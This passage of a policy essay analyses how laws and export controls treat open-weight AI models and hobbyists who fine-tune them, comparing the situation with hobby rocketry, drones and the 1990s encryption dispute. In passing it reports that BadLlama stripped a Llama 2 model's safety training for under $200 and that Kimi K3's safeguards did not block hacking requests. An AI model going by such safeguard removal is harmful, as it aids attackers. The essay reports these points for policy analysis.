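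The department was concerned about a possible jailbreak that would get around the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It restricted two named models based on their capabilities, not their training compute. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The department had reversed its ban on Fable 5 by the beginning of July.

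LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the government for using powers that were not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. Lawyers also questioned whether letting someone use a model on an American computer counts as an export, since the weights stay there.

American export regulations do not cover published software or technology, including model weights. Something counts as published if it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

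A hobbyist can usually share a modified open model with people abroad without an export licence because export controls generally exempt published information, although sanctions and other laws may still apply. The exemption does not reflect a decision that open models are safe. It covers only what is already public, so a government that wanted to use export controls against an open-weight model would have to act before the developer released it.

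The June order also gave foreign open-weight developers a selling point. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence and advertised that anyone could use it across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present the release as a response to the order. The order may have influenced the timing and marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model before the order was issued. Chinese open-weight models were already popular. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different models, they accounted for about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. Many hobbyists therefore depend on models from foreign companies that American export rules do not control.

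### The examples under each rule

The table applies the rules to the two original examples and to the hobbyist who fine-tunes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It assumes the company's licence meets the EU's conditions.

| Rule | Company publishes the 70-billion-parameter model | Hobbyist fine-tunes that model | Hobbyist fine-tunes the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and data summary | No provider duties | No provider duties |
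| California SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered, but the text is unclear |
| US export regulations | No licence once published | No licence once published | No licence once published |

Only the EU requires anything of the small company, because its rules for general-purpose models start at a thousandth of California's threshold.

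### From compute to capability

These results depend heavily on computation remaining a good proxy for danger. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which casts doubt on that assumption. California's law requires a public report only for models above that threshold, so a company could release the most capable model in the world without having to publish a report.

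The July FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Its emergency orders apply only to frontier models, so the Secretary could not use them to suspend a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. The bill requires officials to review the thresholds every two years and to consider improvements in efficiency, but it allows them only to raise the thresholds. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

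*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already argued that nearly every major AI regulation relied on the weakened assumption that models improved mainly because companies used more computation for pretraining. The American thresholds partly address this criticism because they also count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they do not adjust for methods that get more ability out of each operation.

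If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. The three-year figure is less than what the 70-billion-parameter model in the example used. A small company could then publish a model as capable as today's frontier systems without reaching any of the American thresholds or losing Europe's open-source exemption.

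Lawmakers could respond by lowering the thresholds. A threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has proposed, would still not cover the company in the example unless it trained on 24 trillion tokens.

The European Commission can already decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations presents systemic risk, based on factors such as its test performance and number of users. The developer of an open model would then lose the exemption, perhaps after the weights had spread beyond the developer's control. This power covers dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, but it is harder for developers to predict when the Commission will use it than to estimate training compute from the number of parameters and tokens.

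A capability test would be harder still for hobbyists. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better poetry may not know whether it is also more likely to help with a cyberattack, and could hardly afford a professional evaluation. But if the law exempted every small modification, it would miss people who deliberately removed a model's safeguards.

Rules could spare most hobbyists by requiring the original developer to test for such changes before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Its researchers fine-tuned a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Requiring this test would put the cost on a company that can pay for it, but if the model failed, hobbyists would never get the weights.

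## What have open-weight developers won by lobbying, and what could they lose?

Open-weight developers have won a partial exemption from the EU's AI Act and several concessions in a California bill that the governor then vetoed. According to press reports, the White House also left their models out of its August 2026 testing framework. They could still lose access to Chinese models, and Congress may require government approval before anyone publishes the weights of an advanced model. Volunteers and small laboratories campaigned for the European exemption, but by 2026 most of the lobbying came from companies that sell chips, computing power or software.

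### The European exemption

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act made no allowance for open-source projects. People who shared code and models worried that the law would treat an upload as the sale of a finished product. In July 2023 the code-sharing site GitHub joined Hugging Face, Creative Commons, Open Future, EleutherAI and LAION in publishing a paper on the problem. Volunteers had founded EleutherAI and LAION to build open models and datasets, so these two groups were the closest to hobbyists in the coalition.

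The campaign also had a large company behind it, because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes two years of lobbying, including a speech by GitHub's chief executive to policymakers in Brussels.

The European Parliament had already voted in June 2023 to exempt open-source components, though not large general-purpose models. The final act went further and exempted open general-purpose models from two of their four main duties. The coalition had asked for lighter treatment, but so had Mistral, a French company that publishes model weights. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for such models. Those governments had votes on the final text and probably influenced it more than a policy paper did.

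The terms of the exemption suit the coalition better than they suit Meta, because they exclude licences that restrict very large companies, as Meta's Llama licence does.

### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. It eventually covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group.

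Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and many independent researchers opposed the bill. They argued that nobody can shut down a model that strangers have copied, so the bill would in effect stop companies from publishing large ones. They also objected that the original developer could be liable after somebody else had modified the model, and Y Combinator warned that founders could go to jail.

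The bill's supporters replied that the $100 million threshold exempted hobbyists, academics and nearly all startups. Wiener said that the criminal penalty applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state about their safety measures.

Wiener also accepted amendments and presented some of them as a response to open-source developers. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer still controlled. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not count as its developer. Other changes removed the criminal penalty and a proposed new regulator.

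The $10 million threshold would have protected every hobbyist. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take one A100 three or four days, given that chips usually train models at half their top speed or less. Renting the chip at $2 an hour would cost less than $200.

The argument continued after the amendments. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that a "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models they had downloaded. The narrower shutdown duty largely addresses that complaint. The complaint about liability was stronger, because the original developer still had to guard against dangerous modifications by other people. Nobody can know whether Meta would have stopped publishing its largest models for that reason, but if it had, hobbyists would have lost them without ever coming under the law.

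When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, he gave a different objection, that it covered only the most expensive models and could create "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. He then asked Li and two other experts to lead a group on AI policy. The group favoured transparency rules, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach and has no shutdown duty. Open-weight developers therefore influenced California law, though their influence can't be separated from that of Meta and the investors.

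### Washington's view of open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the federal Commerce Department, reported on open-weight models after receiving more than 300 public comments. The agency examined how much danger these models added beyond that of closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The finding depended on what models could do in 2024, so it gave developers no lasting protection.

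The Trump administration was more enthusiastic about open models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it said that America needed "leading open models founded on American values", as The Star's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* (2025) reports. The policy was about competing with China, and some officials soon wanted to keep a Chinese model out of the United States.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

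The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights on July 27. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed it within one generation of the leading American models.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes how officials returned to two plans that the administration had dropped in 2025. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively stop Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The other would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation had killed both plans, but some of them had since left.

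Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that stole intellectual property. Officials accused Moonshot of covertly training Kimi on the output of Anthropic's Fable model, a practice known as distillation. Moonshot denied this. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, thought Fable 5 likely "had no impact" as a source, given the timing.

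An administration official described the Entity List talks as preliminary (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). Another official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" (The Next Web, *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*).

Hosting liability could affect hobbyists more than a ban on downloads. Few home computers can run a model as large as K3, so most individuals would use it through a hosting company, and a company that had to guarantee the model's security might drop it. Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful. The restrictions that Congress has passed apply to the government's own purchases. One is an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems.

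China could also cut off the supply. Sharma notes that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models.

### Who signed the industry letter?

On July 24 a group of companies and organisations published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

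Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories to the open letter on August 2. The updated version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 a day later, including OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models.

The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need similarly capable models, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine. It mentions startups, universities, factories and farms, but not hobbyists. All the signatories are organisations, and a few, such as EleutherAI and Mozilla, are non-profits.

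*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) examined what the signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips to customers who run open models, and it may need those customers more if OpenAI and Anthropic start making their own chips. Replit builds its services on other companies' models and wants cheaper models. OpenAI may worry about officials deciding which models a company can offer, since it had worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

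The Next Web reported that nearly 200 startups in the new Little Tech Association also wrote to the administration on their own behalf, asking for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". One founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if they lost access to Chinese models. Startups have budgets closer to hobbyists' than larger companies do, but they argued about the cost of running a business.

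Chinese developers have their own reasons to give models away. Alibaba uses its open models to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access to its models has tripled since K3's release.

The main provisions and requests serve these groups differently:

| Provision or request | Who gains most | What a hobbyist gets |
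|---|---|---|
| EU exemption from two duties | Small laboratories and companies with fully open licences | More models to download |
| SB 1047's $10 million line for fine-tuning (vetoed) | Startups that adapt large models | Certainty of not being a developer |
| SB 1047's narrower shutdown duty (vetoed) | Meta and other publishers of large models | A steadier supply of weights |
| The letter's call for more computing access | Startups and researchers; Nvidia and cloud companies as suppliers | Probably nothing |
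| The letter's defence of distillation | Laboratories that train on other models' output | Some protection for the same practice at home |
| No liability for hosting Chinese models | Hosts, startups, Moonshot and Alibaba | Access to models too large for a home computer |

Hobbyists gain something from most of these, but they depend on companies continuing to want the same thing. Nvidia, for example, could still sell plenty of chips if only licensed companies were allowed to publish weights.

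### Does the White House framework leave out open weights?

The White House's framework for vetting AI models at first exempted open models, according to several news organisations, though the government has not published the text. The framework carries out a June 2026 executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to advanced models before release. Officials showed the framework to AI companies on August 4. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption, citing three unnamed people.

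The exclusion may not have lasted. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies at the meeting that they might add open models later. On August 13, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Outsiders cannot check whether the White House added them. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

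The timing suggests that lobbying could have helped. Officials presented the framework eleven days after the letter appeared, and Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump and two cabinet members the week before. But the administration had supported American open models since 2025. Several days before the letter, David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, had accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

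The exclusion most benefits American companies that can train frontier-level open models, since hobbyists would have had nothing to submit either way. The exclusion also did little to settle the dispute over Chinese models, whose developers have no reason to cooperate with a voluntary American programme. One lobbyist said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them.

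### The case for restriction

Safety groups argue that a developer cannot recall a published model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Gade, Lermen and colleagues gave good evidence for the second point in *BadLlama* (2023), where they undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities.

Attackers did not need to do that with Kimi K3. British and American government testers studied the model before Moonshot published its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for help with offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

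K3 was better at hacking than earlier open models but well behind the best closed ones. It scored 32% on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 24% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20.

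The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare the models' capabilities, not how much help a member of the public would get from them. An attacker may get more help from a weaker open model than from a closed one that refuses the request.

The gap in ability may also close. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the assessment is the institute's.

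By November, attackers were using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Because some attackers bought resold access, restricting open weights would cut off only some of the models they use.

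Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. In a company post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a ban on Chinese models, arguing that criminals who use them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models developed by startups and universities.

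Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. This objection is serious, and the letter's argument works much better for software, where a company can send a fix to millions of computers within days.

Compulsory tests could also help Anthropic by slowing its competitors, although Anthropic's own models would face the same delays. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues and an advantage for China. His objection does not address what to do about a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

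### Moonshot's attempt at restraint

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement:

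(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

The new model is therefore much better at hacking than its predecessor, even after the removal, probably in part because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company published the weights on November 4, so others can now try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. Moonshot also had a commercial reason to look responsible, since American officials had threatened it with sanctions. But it did give up some performance that a less careful competitor could have advertised.

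Removing data may work better for biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK institute, filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for small models. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and much larger models might be harder to protect.

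### What the next Congress could change

On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group cited benefits to industry such as lower AI costs. These are mainly the interests of companies that build or buy business software.

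Some lawmakers want to help open developers. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

That same month, senators from both parties were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of advanced models it judged unsafe, though a company could challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also give officials a say before release.

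The incoming Democratic majority may go further. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders support the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require laboratories to get a permit to work on "advanced" AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the head of a new government department would define "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology improved. A small laboratory could not be sure that its models would stay below the threshold. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the bill.

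Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This gives open-weight developers another chance to ask for changes. The change that would help hobbyists most is an explicit exemption for small modifications, like the one in SB 1047. The industry letter did not include that request.

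## Which lessons from the hobbies apply to open-weight AI?

Open-weight developers can copy some of the hobbyists' methods by proposing a low-risk class of models, asking for exemptions with simple conditions and monitoring the companies that host models. They are much less likely to succeed in building an association that disciplines its members, because anyone can download a model without joining. The closest legal precedent is from the 1990s, when American programmers fought export controls on encryption code. The exemption that followed still exists.

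### Define a low-risk class before officials do

In the 1960s the National Association of Rocketry helped write a fire code that defined a safe small motor. Nobody had finished a similar code for larger motors by 1994, so ATF applied the small-motor limit to adults.

The AI equivalent would be a definition of models that anyone may publish without special duties. *Beyond the Binary* found no common industry standard for deciding when to release weights. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests assessing each model's risks in light of what is already available. That approach would suit most hobbyists, because a small change to a published model usually adds little danger.

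A low-risk class for open models needs a fixed ceiling on risk as well as a relative test. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, small increases in risk can add up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's August 2025 test of its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about the same as two Chinese open models, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. But the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

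Developers could agree on such a class while Congress is still drafting its bills. Hobbyists can't afford the tests, so they would need help from companies or universities.

### Build a body that can certify and discipline

The rocket associations certify both motors and flyers. An AI association could probably test models, but it could hardly control the people who use them. A flyer needs a certificate to buy a large motor, and usually a club to find a launch site. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home needs neither a certificate nor a club, so expulsion would have almost no effect on them. Hosting sites could give the association some power by listing only approved models, but people could upload the rejected ones elsewhere.

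Europe's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is close to recognised self-regulation, though it gives nobody authority over hobbyists. Companies can follow the code to meet some of their duties under the AI Act, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the French open-weight company Mistral has reportedly committed to it. The code encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, since they can't easily monitor use afterwards.

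### Separate small practitioners from large firms

Model aircraft flyers lost their exemption under Section 336 partly because it also covered people who bought mass-market camera drones. Amateur radio avoided this problem because its rules ban most paid use. AI laws can separate small developers from large ones by revenue, spending or computation, and several American laws and bills already do.

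A ban on paid use would work badly for AI. Many independent developers take donations or do some consulting, and the EU's open-source exemption doesn't cover models whose licences forbid commercial use. A limit on spending or computation would suit these developers better. But a separate exemption for small developers would give large companies less reason to defend those developers, and large companies did most of the lobbying in 2026.

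### Choose a threshold that will age well

ATF and the rocket hobbyists disagreed about where the 62.5-gram limit came from. An AI threshold should have a written justification and a review date, so that people can later debate whether the reason still holds. The July FRONTIER Act requires reviews but lets officials only raise its thresholds. This protects small developers, but if a smaller model causes alarm, Congress might rewrite the law in a hurry. A procedure that allows changes in both directions, after public comment, seems safer for small developers.

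For people who modify models, Europe sets the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model, so it rises as models grow and can become too generous. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the EU's own threshold for systemic risk. A rule based on a share therefore needs a fixed maximum too.

### Prefer conditions to an absolute exemption

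Section 336, which stopped the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft that met its terms, lasted six years. Radio amateurs accepted examinations and limits on use and have kept most of their bands for a century. Other causes contributed to both outcomes, but when an exemption has conditions, officials can at least deal with a new danger without abolishing the exemption.

An AI exemption could require a developer to publish certain information or run a test. Such a requirement is practical if the developer can meet it at home in an evening and an official can check the result online. Conditions about what happens after release are much less practical, because the developer can't see or control other people's copies.

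### Watch suppliers as well as the law

Home chemists lost access to materials through rules on sellers, and drone builders face the same problem with imported parts. In AI, the suppliers are the sites that host weights, the cloud companies that rent out computers and the chipmakers. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Officials who can't control copies of the weights therefore have a reason to regulate these suppliers.

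AI hobbyists have one advantage over home chemists because a model file, unlike a chemical, does not get used up. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary disk. Sharma points out that people can keep such a file forever but still depend on the developer for the next version. Hobbyists also have to rent computers to run the largest models.

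Hobby groups could store copies of models on several sites and ask lawmakers to protect hosts that promptly obey removal orders. Both steps are feasible and would help most hobbyists more than changing a compute threshold they will never reach.

### Where the comparison fails

Drones sold before a ban eventually break, but copies of a published model do not wear out, and nobody can recall them. This is a strong reason to test a model before release, while the developer still controls it, but a weaker reason to burden hobbyists who make small changes to a model that is already public, unless they remove its safeguards.

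AI can also be used to harm people on the other side of the world, for example through a cyberattack, while a hobby rocket might hit someone a few kilometres from the launch site. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that an open release reaches every type of user at once, from skilled individuals to well-funded organisations. Capability thresholds may therefore need to be lower for open models than for closed ones, though the framework suggests raising them over time if the community helps to identify threats.

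Amateur biology is the hobby closest to open-weight AI in this respect, because an engineered organism could spread. DNA suppliers can still refuse a dangerous order from someone who got advice from a model. Hacking has no similar physical step, so this argument is much weaker for cyberattacks.

Compute thresholds also become outdated faster than limits on propellant, because training methods improve much faster than propellant does. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would extend the rules to developers with less money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that compute-based rules already do little to restrict small models on consumer hardware, but that rules on the finished system and its use may still apply. Such rules would let a hobbyist experiment with a model while regulating, for example, a medical product built on it.

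No club oversees the people who use open-weight models, but small rockets did well without one because manufacturers built most of the safety into the motor. AI developers can do something similar by removing dangerous material from the training data, though this looks more promising for biology than for hacking.

Finally, companies make the leading open models, just as companies made the hobbyists' rocket motors and drones. But motor manufacturers needed hobbyists as customers, whereas Alibaba and Moonshot give their models away and earn their money elsewhere, so hobbyists have less commercial influence over them. The law can still set different duties for the company that trains a model and the person who modifies it.

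### The encryption dispute

In the early 1990s, American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him he needed one for the code, his paper about it and instructions in English. He sued in February 1995.

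The government moved these controls to the Commerce Department in 1996. The new rules required a licence to export encryption code on a disk, but not to export the same code printed in a book. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that this licensing system violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that no deadline applied once an application reached the President, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

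The court withdrew its opinion that September to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, although people often cite the case as the victory that freed encryption. Rozenshtein (2024) writes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department settled with Bernstein. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that he also challenged the new rules and lost in 2003 because the judge held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

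The new rules were much easier to follow. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control Regulations* (2000), anyone could publish open-source encryption code if they emailed the government its web address or a copy. Officials did not review the code first, and publishers did not have to screen the people who downloaded it. The bureau estimated that the notice would take five minutes. Its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, now requires a notice only for published code that uses "non-standard cryptography", according to its regulation *Encryption items*.

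Bernstein's lawsuit may have helped, since the White House announced the new policy four months after the 1999 ruling. But the policy also freed commercial encryption products, which software companies wanted to sell abroad. CEPA's *Curbing Code* cites a think tank's argument that the controls had undermined American competitiveness and that there was little evidence they worked. Bernstein and the software industry wanted much the same thing, as individuals and industries did in several of the hobbies.

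A literal copy of the encryption rule would not exempt most open-weight models. According to BIS's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, published object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is exempt from the export rules when the matching source code is public too. Weights resemble object code, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers who publish them do not release their training code or data. The general export exemption for published information currently covers these weights anyway, but a new law might not exempt them.

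### Are model weights speech?

If weights counted as speech, the government would find it harder to require a licence to publish them. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment might limit the department's options on open models. EFF, another digital-rights group, applies the slogan "code is speech" to export controls on language models.

Rozenshtein disagrees because programmers read source code to understand one another's ideas, while even an expert can't read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. He allows some exceptions. For example, a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models, and somebody might publish weights as a protest.

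The Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* strengthens Rozenshtein's position. New Jersey had made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state, and the publisher Defense Distributed argued that its files were speech. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of it communicates ideas. Judges must consider the code's type, purpose and content, and who is communicating with whom. The company lost because its complaint gave too few facts about the files, so the court never decided whether they were speech.

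Weights that a developer publishes only for people to run would probably fail this test. A developer who publishes weights so that researchers can study how the model works would have a better case, especially with evidence that researchers do study it.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case.

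Even a ruling that weights are speech might not help open-weight developers much. In 2001 a different appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld the law against distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did. The Ninth Circuit's criticisms of the licensing procedure are more useful. If Congress requires approval before release, developers can ask for clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a court, whether or not weights are speech.

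The comparison with object code could also help developers in export disputes. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, American rules can treat showing source code to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but not showing them object code. A company that accepted the comparison would weaken its claim to free-speech protection but gain an argument against orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

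### An exemption by threshold

A law could state that someone is not a model's developer if their own training used less than 10^22 operations, whichever published model they started with. This would settle whose computation counts, which the FRONTIER Act leaves unclear. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the limit would allow training on about 24 billion tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the hobbyist in the earlier example used. That much training would cost about $35,000 on A100 chips running at half their peak speed and costing $2 an hour each. Officials would review the limit every two years and could raise or lower it after public comment.

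Safety advocates' strongest objection is that removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $35,000. BadLlama reports doing it for under $200, and a threshold low enough to cover that work would also cover many harmless hobbyists. The advocates are right about the danger, but a duty to publish reports would hardly stop a malicious person. A separate ban on deliberately publishing models without safeguards would address the problem more directly, though it would need an exception for security research.

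Open-model advocates could object that if duties on the original developers led them to stop publishing weights, hobbyists would keep the right to modify models but have no new ones to work on. A threshold for modifiers can't solve this problem, so independent developers who train their own models would need separate terms.

### An exemption with conditions

If Congress requires approval before anyone publishes advanced weights, it could exempt developers who have spent less than $10 million on AI over the previous three years, provided that they:

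- run a free, standard safety test supplied by the government before publishing
- email the government the test result and the web address of the weights
- publish a short description of the original model, the training data and the intended uses

A developer whose model scored above a set danger level would have to wait 30 days, and could then publish it unless officials had obtained a court order. Similarly, the 2000 encryption rules let companies export a product that needed review once 30 days had passed, unless the government told them otherwise. A developer who broke a condition would lose the exemption only for that release, as a recreational drone flyer who breaks one loses theirs only for that flight.

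Safety advocates' strongest objection would probably be that a cheap test can miss abilities that an attacker could bring out with further training. If officials discovered the mistake after publication, they could not recall the weights. The government could reduce this risk by fine-tuning a sample of models itself and updating the test, but some dangerous models would still pass. That remaining risk is a good reason to keep the spending limit low and to exclude the most capable models from the exemption, whoever trained them.

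Open-model advocates would worry most that the government could turn the test into a licence by gradually lowering the permitted score. The notice requirement for encryption code became less demanding over time, but officials may become more worried about AI as models improve. Congress could guard against a gradual lowering by writing the permitted score into law, though it would then have to amend the law whenever the score needed to change.
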